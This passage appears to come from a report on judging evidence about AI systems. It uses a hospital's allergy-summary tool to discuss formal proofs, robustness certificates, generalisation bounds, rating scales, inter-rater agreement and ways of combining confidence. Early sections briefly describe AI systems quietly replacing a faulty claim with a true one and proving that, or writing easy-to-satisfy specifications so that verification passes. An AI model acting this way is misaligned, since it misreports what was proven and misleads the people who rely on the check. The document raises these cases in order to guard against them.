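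AI can translate claims into formal language, but it makes mistakes more often when the claims are incorrect, which is when mistakes matter most. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged that it had handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps. In 12 cases, the system silently corrected a small student error that Lean would have rejected. A vendor's AI could similarly change a faulty claim into a similar true one and prove that instead.

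Asking an AI to work out the specification from the program is also risky. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models received written requirements and code that was sometimes wrong. When the code was wrong, the models sometimes wrote specifications that were weak or repeated its mistake, and better prompts did not completely solve the problem. If the hospital's program read the wrong field, a specification written this way might require it to read that field.

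The usual verification methods check whether a program satisfies its specification. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that they offer little way to assess the specification itself. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) therefore separates three questions about AI-written code: whether the verifier accepts it, whether it is tied to a specification from outside the program, and whether that specification means what people intended. An AI that writes both the program and the specification could pass the first check by writing a specification that is easy to satisfy.

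Faithfulness can itself be graded. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use a language model to compare each formal statement with the original claim. It scores the premises, the conclusion and the overall meaning from 0 to 1, and their system combines the scores as

√(premises × conclusion) × overall

A statement that keeps every premise (1), badly weakens the conclusion (0.25) and scores 0.8 overall would get a final score of 0.4. The system counts a Lean proof as evidence only if its statement is faithful enough. On 350 olympiad problems, the system correctly found the first error in a written proof, or correctly found none, 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% when the same model judged the proofs directly. The improvement is useful, but an AI still judges faithfulness, so Lean's certainty does not extend to that judgement.

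### Certified robustness

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model gives the same answer for every input within a fixed distance of one particular input. For an X-ray classifier, it might show that the answer stays "pneumonia" however someone changes the pixels, as long as the total change is small enough.

One method follows ranges of values through the network. If a pixel can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the verifier calculates the range that each internal value can take, and then the range of each output score. The certificate holds if the lowest possible score for "pneumonia" is higher than the highest possible score for any other answer.

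The ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose x is between 0 and 1 and the network calculates x − x/2. A verifier that treats the two terms separately gets a range from −0.5 to 1, although the true range is 0 to 0.5. This excess builds up from layer to layer, much as worst-case assumptions do in compact proofs, and is a serious obstacle to verifying a model as large as the one that writes the hospital's summaries.

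Another method, randomised smoothing, works on networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has a probability of at least p, which is more than one half. The answer then cannot change within a distance of

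r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that corresponds to p. If p is 0.99, r is about 2.33σ.

But nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from a sample. If the network gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies, the 95% lower limit on p is about 0.997, and r is 2.75σ. Ten times as many copies would raise r only to 3.43σ. The certificate therefore depends on a test and has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies to the smoothed system, not the original network, so a hospital that bought the original could not rely on it.

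The relevance of such a certificate depends on what could go wrong. It is useful against slight scanner noise but doesn't help much against an attacker who can rotate the image or cover part of it, since these changes are usually far outside the certified distance. A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. A system that writes "no known allergies" for everyone is perfectly robust, but it is wrong about every patient who has a known allergy.

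Robustness is even harder to interpret for text, where a tiny change can reverse the meaning. "Allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" differ by one word, and the summary should change. The hospital would want a certificate only for changes that preserve the meaning, such as common misspellings of drug names. If the hospital listed 50 misspellings of "penicillin", the vendor could try them all in a given record and would not need a clever proof.

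### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a proven limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. One standard version uses the number of bits, C, needed to store the model in a format chosen before training. If the model learned from m independent examples, then with a probability of at least 95% over the random choice of examples,

true error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + ln 20) / 2m]

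The error here is an average between 0 and 1, such as the share of next words that the model predicts wrongly. A model that can be stored in fewer bits can memorise less of its training data, so its training error is a better guide to its error on new examples.

For an illustrative language model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, trained on a billion independent documents, the square-root term that the bound adds to the training error is about 6.2. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is worthless. If researchers could compress the model to 10 million bits, the added term would fall to 0.059. This would guarantee that the compressed model's error on new documents is at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error, but the guarantee would not cover the original model that people use.

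This result would be true and surprising, given how many parameters the original has, but almost useless to the hospital. The bound covers average word prediction on documents like those in the training data, while the hospital cares about allergies in its own patients' notes. Even if the bound covered the right kind of error, its added term of 5.9 points would be 59 times the hospital's allowance of 0.1%. Cutting that term to 0.1 points would take about 3.5 trillion independent documents, and web documents often aren't independent because they contain text copied from one another.

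An ordinary test can give a tighter limit. With 100,000 new documents from the same source, the true error is at most about 0.4 points above the measured error, with the same 95% confidence and without compressing anything. A generalisation bound is probably most useful for helping to explain why large models don't just memorise.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that the guarantees of learning theory typically concern narrow performance measures. They hope that a better theory of how networks generalise could let people extrapolate from limited tests to a broader range of situations. Such extrapolation would make the guarantees more relevant, but the bound above doesn't allow it, because it assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old.

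### The hospital's proof and tests together

The hospital can use E1 for the cases it covers and tests for the rest. If the proof rules out all errors for the 70%, the overall error rate is 0.3 × q, where q is the error rate for the other patients, so q must be below 1 in 300. By the 3/n rule, about 900 free-text cases without an error would support that limit with 95% confidence. Without the proof, the hospital would need about 3,000 error-free cases from all allergy patients. If the pharmacists found one error among the free-text cases, they would need about 1,420 of those cases in total.

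The proof saves the pharmacists less work than it seems to. A random group of 3,000 allergy patients would include about 900 whose allergy is recorded only in the notes, so the pharmacists would still have to check those 900 and could skip only the other 2,100. They must also find the 900, and because no structured field lists them, someone may first have to search the notes of many other patients.

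The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The hospital runs the verified program, and its settings point to the right field.
- The structured field is complete and correct for every patient in the 70%. Patients with one allergy in the field and another only in the notes belong in the 30%.
- Nothing else in the summary contradicts the allergy line. The program might copy "penicillin" correctly while the AI writes "no known allergies" two paragraphs later.
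- The share of free-text patients stays at 30%. If it rose to 40%, q would have to be below 0.25%, and the test would need about 1,200 cases.
- The 900 cases are independent and typical of the wards that will use the system, and the pharmacists catch every error.

E3 doesn't become much stronger when combined with the proof. If all 400 patients had a drug allergy, about 120 would have had it recorded only in the notes. If the one error was in that group, the upper bound on q is about 3.9%, which gives an overall bound of 1.2%, the same as before. But the pharmacists should check which group the error came from, because if the patient's allergy was in the structured field, at least one of the proof's assumptions is false.

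The assumption about the structured field matters most. Suppose the field is wrong for 1 in 1,000 of the patients in the 70%. Copying it produces errors for 0.07% of all allergy patients, so errors in the free-text group can affect at most another 0.03%. Now q must be below 0.1%, and the pharmacists need 3,000 error-free free-text cases instead of 900. If the field is wrong for 1 in 700, the claim fails even if the system handles every free-text note perfectly.

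Checking the field could take more work than the proof saves. Showing that the field is wrong for fewer than 1 patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 comparisons without a mistake. The hospital therefore needs some other reason to trust the field, such as nurses routinely confirming it with every patient on admission. It could instead limit the claim to allergies as the record states them, but then a summary that copied the wrong drug from the record would count as correct.

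## Writing a scale and testing whether raters use it well

The hospital's evidence now has nine ratings. The vendor's proof (E1), for example, is rated 4 for correctness, 2 for relevance and 1 for understandability. A second assessor with the same tables might have chosen other numbers. Even if assessors agreed, a result rated 4 for correctness might be no more likely to hold up than one rated 2. Researchers have tested medical and intelligence scales for both problems, and the scales did worse than their long use would suggest.

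### Choosing what to grade

Each scale should measure one quality, because a rater who finds a report strong in one respect and weak in another has no correct rating to give on a scale that covers both. The usual remedy is to write two scales, which works only if raters can distinguish the two qualities.

The Admiralty code is a good test of whether raters can judge two qualities independently. British naval intelligence developed it during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. An officer rates the source of a report from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and its content from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the officer cannot judge the source or the content, respectively. A probably true report from a fairly reliable source is rated C2. The US Army's manual told officers to make the two ratings independently.

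In practice the letter and number usually matched. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) cites an army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in 1968. There, 87% of the ratings paired a letter with the corresponding number (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% of all ratings were B2. Reliable sources do send more true reports, so the matches don't prove that the officers confused the two scales. But a rating shared by three reports in four can't help anyone choose between those reports.

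Samet asked 37 army captains near the end of an intelligence course what the ratings meant to them. In one task, a computer fault had supposedly deleted one of a report's two ratings, and the captains estimated the missing rating from the other. Ten treated the remaining rating as no help, which is what independence implies. The other 27 treated the two ratings as related, and on average thought that a report from a source rated C would most likely be rated 3 for content. When Samet asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not make the two judgements truly independently.

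The captains also relied more on the content scale than on the source scale. Samet gave them 100 pairs of conflicting reports, in which one report had the better source rating and the other had the better content rating. They believed the one with the better content rating 72% of the time, and 78% of the time two weeks later. They thought a confirmed report from an unreliable source had about a 75% chance of being true, but gave an improbable report from a completely reliable source less than a 40% chance. Relying more on the content rating seems sensible, because the manual defines it as the probability that the report is true given everything else known. Samet suggested replacing both scales with a single number for that probability, and 21 of the captains also wanted a single scale.

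Separate ratings would suit the hospital better than a single number, because the three properties have different remedies. Low correctness calls for an independent check, low relevance for a different test, and low understandability for a clearer report or access to the data. But the hospital should expect its assessors to have trouble telling the properties apart too.

The hospital can test for this with evidence that should get very different ratings on the three scales. The proof that a program never reads outside its own memory is correct but barely relevant to allergies, and the note claiming that no ward had complained is clear but false. If assessors give each of these about the same level on all three scales, they are not judging correctness, relevance and understandability separately.

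### Anchors and levels

The Admiralty code's labels are poor anchors because they don't specify how often a "fairly reliable" source is right. When Samet asked the captains for a number, their answers for "fairly reliable" ranged from 40% to 80%, as did their answers for "possibly true". Yet they largely agreed about which reports were better, ranking the 25 combinations of source and content in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.89.

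Adding numbers to the labels doesn't necessarily solve the problem. US intelligence has a scheme that gives each probability phrase a numerical range. Wintle and colleagues found in 2019 that the scheme did not produce the shared understanding one would expect for matters of national security, according to *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*.

An anchor is safer if it names a fact that two raters could look up if they disagreed. All the levels also need to describe the same kind of fact. An officer can check whether a report is "confirmed by other sources", but "probably true" is a judgement, and Samet points out that the two can conflict. If a few sources confirm each other about something wildly improbable, the report could be rated 1 or 5.

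The hospital's correctness scale has a similar fault. Level 3 requires both an independent check and a stated bound, so a result with a check but no bound doesn't fit any level. The hospital could leave out the bound, because it mostly describes strength, or how much the result shows. A better anchor would be "someone with no ties to the vendor has reread at least 300 of the outputs, and the report lists every disagreement".

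Factual anchors can turn rating into box-ticking, as users of a US intelligence scale have found. Congress demanded better standards of analysis after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence turned these standards into a scale for rating intelligence reports. The scale has nine criteria, such as explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives, and most are rated from "poor" to "excellent", with a detailed description of each level.

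In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people use eight of these criteria to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Several complained that scores depended more on whether a feature was present than on how good it was, and one said that reports got credit for "just putting headings and separating information". Another noticed that a report could get a "fair" for stating a probability with no explanation, but lose marks for explaining it wrongly. Critics of the scale also object that raters have to check for each strength in turn, when an expert might spot a fatal flaw in a few minutes.

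Vendors could exploit the new anchor in the same way. A vendor could pay a consultant to skim 300 summaries in an afternoon and meet the wording of level 3. Raters therefore still need some discretion and should write down why they used it.

Choosing the number of levels is also hard. A rater in Marcoci and colleagues' study wanted another level between "fair" and "good", because some reports gave more than a "little" detail but less than a "considerable" amount. An extra level would have created two new borders for raters to disagree about, so a clearer border between "fair" and "good" would probably have helped more.

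In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use 18 scales to grade how demanding a task is, for instance in logical reasoning or knowledge of science. They give each scale six levels, from 0 to 5+, because they think people and language models struggle to make finer distinctions on a single scale. They also try to give each step the same meaning. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can do a task at level 3, and about one in 1,000 at level 4.

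An evidence scale could copy this idea. Each step up in correctness might mean that half as many results later turn out to be wrong. The numbers would then show the size of the difference between ratings as well as their order, but someone would have to check that errors did halve with each step.

### Measuring agreement

Once the anchors are written, several people should use them to rate the same examples. Zhou and colleagues picked 50 tasks for each scale, with at least three at every level, and three people independently rated each task. The raters then met to discuss every task on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. They traced their disagreements to misread words, gaps in knowledge, cultural differences and possibly tiredness. Rewriting an anchor would fix only the misread words. The raters had also written the paper,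 so other people might agree less.

Suppose two of the hospital's pharmacists rate the same 50 vendor results for correctness and use only levels 2, 3 and 4. The table shows how many results get each pair of ratings.

| | Second pharmacist: 2 | Second pharmacist: 3 | Second pharmacist: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist: 2 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| First pharmacist: 3 | 5 | 12 | 3 | 20 |
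| First pharmacist: 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

The pharmacists agree on 32 results, or 64%, but some of this is luck. Each gives a 2 to 40% of the results, a 3 to 40% and a 4 to 20%. If they assigned those ratings at random, they would still agree 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 36% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (0.64 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.44

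A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. But this version counts a 2 against a 4 the same as a 2 against a 3. Weighted kappa penalizes larger differences more, usually by the square of the distance, so a difference of one level counts as 1 and a difference of two levels counts as 4. The pharmacists have 16 differences of one level and 2 of two levels, for a total of 16 + 8 = 24. Random ratings would produce on average 24 differences of one level and 8 of two levels, for a total of 24 + 32 = 56.

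weighted kappa = 1 − 24/56 = 0.57

If a difference of two levels were weighted only 2, kappa would be 0.50. The same table can give a kappa of 0.44, 0.50 or 0.57 depending on the weights, so a report that includes a kappa should also include the weights used.

Designers can also make agreement look better by merging levels. If the hospital combined levels 2 and 3, the pharmacists would agree on 84% of the results instead of 64%, although neither had changed their mind. Plain kappa would rise only from 0.44 to 0.50, and the hospital would lose the distinction between a result that an outsider has checked and one that nobody has checked.

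Kappa can also be misleadingly low. Suppose each pharmacist gives a 4 to 48 of the 50 results and a 3 to the other two, but they pick different results for the 3s. They agree on 92% of the results, but kappa is slightly below zero, because random ratings in these proportions would agree about as often. The pharmacists may be good raters, but this set can't show it, so the examples should include plenty of weak evidence as well as strong.

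Agreement figures from different studies are often hard to compare. Average agreement among the human raters in Zhou and colleagues' study was 0.83, while the figure for a single rater in Marcoci and colleagues' study was only 0.37. The first figure compares the spread of the ratings with that of random ratings spaced evenly over the scale, so it is high whenever most items get similar levels. The second is an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the reports. It is usually close to a weighted kappa with squared distances. Marcoci and colleagues' raters may well have agreed less, but the gap between 0.83 and 0.37 exaggerates the difference.

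Still, 0.37 is poor, and it came after two hours of training in which the raters scored sample reports, argued about their differences and agreed on how to read the criteria. Averaging several people's scores helped much more. The figure was 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen. A standard formula predicts nearly the same improvement. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

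k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

which gives 0.64 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen. These figures mean that the average of one group would be close to the average of another. The people within each group agree no better than before, and averaging can't remove a mistake that they all make.

### Revising the scale

Marcoci and colleagues found that dropping one criterion, the effective use of visual information, raised the reliability for three raters from 0.61 to 0.76. Doubling the raters to six instead would have raised it to 0.77. Dropping the criterion seems reasonable, because good reasoning often doesn't need a chart.

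But the statistics also suggested removing a much more important criterion, whether the report "makes accurate judgments". Scores on it were only weakly related to scores on the other criteria, so removing it would have made the scale more consistent. Without it, though, a well-presented report with the wrong answer could have received top marks. If designers choose criteria by how well raters agree on them, the scale may end up measuring only qualities that are easy to see.

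More elaborate instructions may not help either. Samet cites a follow-up study by Baker and Mace, in which officers' ratings differed from their school's official answers 15% of the time for the source and 49% for the content. The officers did no better with a diagram that led them to a rating through a series of simple questions.

After any revision, raters need new examples. They will remember what they decided about the old ones, so their agreement on those would be due partly to memory and not only to better anchors.

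### Whether higher grades hold up

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so a scale also needs a test against what happens later. The best evidence comes from GRADE, a widely used medical scale for rating the findings of a group of studies. Its four grades are high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials normally start at "high" and lose one or more grades for each serious problem. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) lists the five kinds of problem that GRADE considers. The table adds equivalents for the hospital's AI system, but these equivalents are not part of GRADE.

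| Reason for marking down | What it means in medicine | Equivalent for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Faults in the way researchers ran the trials | A checking script that accepts bad summaries |
| Imprecision | Too little data to pin down the effect | 1 error in a pilot of only 400 |
| Inconsistency | Trials of the same treatment disagree | Pilots at two hospitals find very different error rates |
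| Indirectness | The patients, treatment or outcome differ from those in question | Synthetic records |
| Reporting bias | Unfavourable results are missing | The vendor reports only its best run |

Bias and missing results are mostly problems of correctness, indirectness is a problem of relevance, and imprecision affects strength. GRADE therefore combines several of the properties that the hospital grades separately, and none of its five reasons concerns understandability.

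A high grade implies that new trials are unlikely to change the result much. To test this, Gartlehner and colleagues took 50 medical findings from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical trials. Each finding had a high grade and was based on more than eight randomised trials. The researchers combined the trials in order of publication and wrote 160 summaries of what doctors would have known at earlier dates, for instance after the first four trials. Two reviewers from a group of thirteen professionals graded each summary without seeing the final result. The researchers called an early result stable if it stayed about the same size and didn't gain or lose statistical significance.

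The two reviewers agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.56, although every reviewer had done a calibration exercise. They then settled their differences, but the final grades were poor predictors of whether results would stay stable. Gartlehner and colleagues had surveyed people who write and use such reviews, who expected at least 86% of high-grade results to stay stable. Only 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. They expected no more than 33% of lowest-grade results to stay stable, but 54% did even on the strictest definition.

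The study also measured how well the grades separated stable results from unstable ones. It used the C index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen stable result has a higher grade than a randomly chosen unstable one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5, and GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58.

These figures probably make GRADE look worse than it is. Only 17 summaries received a high grade, so the difference between 71% and 86% is about three summaries. The sample also included only findings that ended up with a high grade. This leaves out questions on which the evidence stayed poor, and may explain why so many weak early results matched the final ones. The early trials also counted towards the final results, which made a match more likely. Even so, Gartlehner and colleagues think that many of the low grades were too strict. A grade that is too low also does harm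 if it leads a hospital to reject a useful system.

A later study, *Empirical evaluation of fundamental principles of evidence-based medicine*, compared original Cochrane reviews with their updates. Low-quality evidence changed more often than high-quality evidence, as GRADE implies, but the size of the measured effects did not differ systematically between the two. GRADE's grades seem to predict somewhat what will last, but much less well than labels like "high" and "very low" suggest.

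### Language models as raters

A language model can rate documents much faster than a committee, but it has many of the same problems as human raters. *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes an attempt by Nesta, a UK foundation, to have a model give research documents up to five stars. Nesta wrote a rubric, but the ratings were inconsistent and the model had difficulty handling different types of document. Users couldn't tell how the model had reached a score, so they couldn't challenge it.

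Nesta then narrowed the model's task to using a title and abstract to classify a document by type, such as a systematic review or an expert opinion. Fixed rules turn the category into a score and lower that score if, for example, a causal study has a small sample. Users can see the category and the model's explanation for it.

The best model chose the right category for 76.7% of 90 documents that people had labelled, making 21 mistakes. A weighted kappa would show whether it confused neighbouring categories or put expert opinions at the top, which the percentage doesn't show. The rules also give more weight to the type of study than to its quality, so a careless systematic review still starts with five stars. These rules are easier to explain than the old score, but they aren't necessarily more accurate.

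Models can agree with people quite well when the anchors are detailed. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 0.86 against the consensus of Zhou and colleagues' human raters, slightly higher than those raters scored against each other. But Zhou and colleagues also asked it to find wrong answers in the benchmarks they were using. When a person reviewed 50 answers that the model had called surely wrong, the person agreed on 32% of them, disagreed on 6% and couldn't tell for the other 62%. High agreement on easy judgements is therefore weak evidence that a model's ratings are reliable for material that people can't check.

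In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's views, and then revise their estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried to replace the whole panel of experts with five copies of the same model, each with a different invented background, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer.

The copies first estimated how often various AI agents would succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the scores of the other agents. The correlation between their estimates and the true success rates ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. A rater whose estimates were always twice the true rate would have a correlation of 1, so these figures don't show how close the estimates were. The estimates also depended on the evidence, as they should. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on one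 benchmark fell from over 0.85 to about zero.

The second test had no known answers. Two panels of human experts had estimated how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with the help of AI models of different ability. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one panel's by only 5.0 points, while Claude Opus 4.1's differed from the same panel's by 12.8 points. GPT-5.1's estimates must therefore have differed from the other panel's by at least 11.6 points. The result shows that a model can resemble one group of experts, but not that either is right.

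The invented backgrounds made little difference. When Lorenz and Fritz gave all five copies the same background, the estimates changed by only 2 to 3 points. Averaging the five copies will therefore not remove the model's own biases. For example, the model might rate text like its own higher, which would matter if the vendor had used the same model to write its report. The hospital could check for this by having a pharmacist rewrite the report in plain words, with the same facts, and seeing whether the correctness rating changes.

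The hospital could also copy the researchers' test of hiding information. If it deletes the sentence saying an outsider checked the results, the model's correctness rating should fall and its relevance rating should stay the same. A model that fails this test is not processing the evidence properly, though one that passes could still give wrong ratings.

### Calibration when outcomes are rare or late

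Gartlehner and colleagues could test GRADE because later trials had already answered their 50 questions. The hospital can't easily do the same. By the time anyone knows whether its system errs once in 1,000 summaries, the vendor may have replaced it. Patient harm is an even worse guide, because most allergy errors won't injure anyone, and almost any rating would look good if there were no injuries. The hospital needs outcomes it can observe sooner, and these differ for each scale.

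For correctness, the natural outcome is whether someone else gets the same result when they repeat the test on the same version of the system. The hospital should randomly select results to repeat from every rating level. If it repeats only the results it already doubts, the 4s will seem reliable because nobody has tested them again. It will also need many repeats. If 18 of 20 results rated 4 were reproduced, the true share of reproducible 4s could still be as low as 72% (the 95% lower bound), so hospitals that buy similar systems would benefit from pooling their records.

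For relevance, the outcome is whether the error rate in a test matches the rate in actual use. Comparing these rates takes too long when errors are rare, because a pilot of 400 is too small to distinguish an acceptable system from one that errs five times too often. The hospital could look at more common errors instead, such as missing follow-up appointments. If synthetic tests badly underestimate the rate of those errors, the hospital should also trust the tests less about allergies. But the two kinds of error may have different causes, so this comparison also needs a judgement about relevance.

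Understandability is the easiest to calibrate because the hospital can, the same afternoon, ask its committee questions like the one about the pilot's true error rate.

The hospital could also plant faults, for example by taking a sound test report, changing the script so that blank allergy lines count as correct, and seeing whether raters lower their correctness rating. The hospital would know the right answer at once, but it can only plant faults that somebody has already thought of, so raters who catch them all may still miss a new kind.

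Old evidence about AI offers another way to repeat what Gartlehner and colleagues did. Raters could grade benchmark results using only what was known before the benchmarks were audited, and the hospital could then check whether the higher-rated results held up under the audits. Human experts may remember what happened to SWE-bench Verified, an obvious example, and a language model may have read about the audit in its training data. Lorenz and Fritz had the same worry, so they used two benchmarks released after their models' training data ended. Audits are therefore useful for testing a model's ratings only if they were published after its training, and each new model will need new ones.

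## Combining separate ratings into one judgement

The hospital has to decide from nine ratings whether to rely on the allergy claim. It could look at the ratings side by side, take the lowest, average them, or replace them with probabilities. The table shows the results of the first three methods.

| Evidence | Correctness | Relevance | Understandability | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
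| E1, proof about the allergy field | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| E2, test on 3,000 synthetic records | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| E3, pilot of 400 real summaries | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 |

### Side by side

Reporting the ratings side by side requires the fewest assumptions. E3 scores higher than E2 on every scale, so the hospital can prefer it without deciding how much each property matters. The separate ratings also show what needs fixing.

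But the committee still has to reach a decision, and its members may combine the ratings in their heads without explaining how. A member who trusts proofs could favour E1 while another who can't read them ignores it, and both could cite the same table. A large assurance case might have 200 pieces of evidence and so 600 ratings, too many to weigh up at a glance.

The table also doesn't show how its rows are connected. If the vendor's script and the pharmacists both miss the change from "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy", E2 and E3 share a fault that separate ratings would not reveal.

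### Taking the lowest

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026), an anonymous position paper on when to allow AI in fields such as medicine and lending, makes a good case for taking the lowest rating. It checks each use of an AI system for six things, including monitoring after release, a named responsible party, and a way for affected people to appeal. Each is either present (1) or absent (0), and a single 0 blocks the use. The six can't replace one another, since a good appeals process won't reveal that a system has become less accurate. Developers also can't improve the result by working on something that is already good.

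The lowest rating shows what to fix next, which in medicine is often monitoring. The paper cites a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, only 62 of which had a prospective study planned for after release.

The same reasoning applies to correctness and relevance, because a result is useless if it is either false or about the wrong thing. It applies less well to understandability, because a proof can be correct and relevant even if the committee can't read it.

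The rule also works better with yes-or-no conditions than with levels from 0 to 4. The steps on a scale don't have to be equal, but the rule compares levels between scales. It ranks E2 above E1 because a 2 for relevance is higher than a 1 for understandability, but nobody has shown that these levels correspond. It also ignores every rating except the lowest, so evidence rated 4/4/1 gets the same result as evidence rated 1/1/1, even though the first might lack only a clear explanation.

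The rule of taking the lowest rating is a bad way to combine separate pieces of evidence. The lowest rating in the table is E1's 1, so the hospital could raise its overall score by discarding the proof. The rule makes sense for conditions that must all hold, but not for results that add to one another.

### Averaging

Averaging treats every step on a scale as the same size. E1 and E2 tie, with ratings that add up to 7 each, only because of this assumption. If the hospital thinks a machine-checked proof is a huge advance and counts level 4 as 6 points, E1 gets 9 and E2 still gets 7. If it thinks the big step is from 1 to 2, and counts levels 2, 3 and 4 as 4, 5 and 6 points, E1 gets 11 and E2 gets 13. Both sets of points keep the levels in the same order, so an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either.

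Even with equal steps, averaging lets a high rating for correctness make up for a low one for relevance. The proof that the vendor's program never reads outside its own memory gets a 4 for correctness and a 0 for relevance. If the vendor explains the proof well and the committee can rerun the checker, it also gets a 4 for understandability. Its average is then 2.7, which is higher than E2's, although only E2 is relevant to allergies.

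Doubling the weight of relevance would rank E2 first again, but the irrelevant proof would still score 2 out of 4. Someone would also have to justify the weights. As Mukundan and colleagues point out, the weights define what an index represents, so statistics alone can't determine them.

Some published methods contain similar mistakes. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes a method that calculates confidence in a computation as the weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in its proof. With equal weights, a perfect proof of a worthless specification would result in 50% confidence in the computation.

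Averages are useful when the numbers have equal steps and a high value really offsets a low one. For example, if a system is tested on two groups of patients, its overall error rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by group size. Averaging several people's ratings of the same property is also reasonable if the steps are roughly equal, because some of their errors cancel out.

### Converting to probabilities

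Unlike ratings, probabilities have equal steps and a fixed meaning. But the hospital can't convert a 3 for correctness into a probability unless it knows how often results rated 3 turn out to be correct. Without records of this, experts have to estimate the probabilities directly.

Multiplying the probability that a result is true (correctness) by the probability that the claim is true if the result is (relevance) gives a minimum for the probability of the claim. Understandability affects whether the committee can check these estimates. It isn't a factor in the product, because a claim doesn't become less likely when the committee can't understand the evidence.

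Bloomfield and Rushby set out a full method in December 2025. They use it only on arguments that have already passed a logical review, in which reviewers have also dealt with the known objections. The assessors then work upwards from the evidence:

1. They estimate the probability that each useful claim is true, given what someone measured.
2. They multiply this by their confidence in the side-claim, the condition that the step depends on.
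3. Where several subclaims support a higher claim, they work out how the subclaims are related and choose a formula to match.
4. They multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim for that step, and repeat until they reach the top claim.

Suppose a step has one subclaim. If the assessors are 80% confident in the subclaim and 90% confident in the side-claim, and they reduce the product of the two by 5% because the inference is imperfect, their confidence in the higher claim is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 68.4%.

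The formula chosen in the third step can matter more than the estimates. The table uses one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, in which confidence in three subclaims is 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The claim needs all three, and any links between them are unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |
| The claim needs all three, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61.2% |
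| Each builds on the one before | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk (50%, 30% and 20%) | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| They address the same doubts and overlap completely | The highest of the three | 90% |
| They address the same doubts independently | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

(In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidence in the second and third subclaims if the earlier ones are true.)

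When a claim is true only if all its subclaims are true, the doubt about the claim is at most the sum of the doubts about the subclaims. With doubts of 5% and 10%, the total is 15% in the worst case, where the two subclaims are never false together. If the subclaims are independent, the total is 14.5%, so independence makes little difference.

Independence matters much more when the subclaims back each other up. Suppose testing leaves a 5% doubt about whether a program is free of unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, leaves a 10% doubt. If the two methods fail independently, the combined doubt is 0.5%. If static analysis misses everything that testing misses, the doubt stays at 5%.

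Bloomfield and Rushby put the independence assumption in a side-claim. If the assessors are 90% confident in it, their overall confidence is 0.90 × 99.5%, or about 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% they would have from testing alone, so adding a second method has reduced their confidence. It seems better to fall back on the 95% when the side-claim is false, which gives 0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95%, or about 99%.

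A weighted average can also overstate confidence. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an argument covers two hazards separately and then together, with confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% and weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. The weighted average is 90.5%, which is reasonable for the claim that the system will cope with whichever situation arises, but confidence that it can cope with all three can't be higher than 80%.

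The hospital could easily make this mistake. Suppose it is 99% confident that the system is good enough for patients whose allergy is in the structured field, and 40% confident for the rest. Weighting by the number of patients gives 81%. But if the system errs on more than 1 in 300 of the second group, the claim is false no matter how well it handles the first group, so the hospital's confidence should be at most 40%. Bloomfield and Rushby weight by share of the risk instead, which would put nearly all the weight on the second group.

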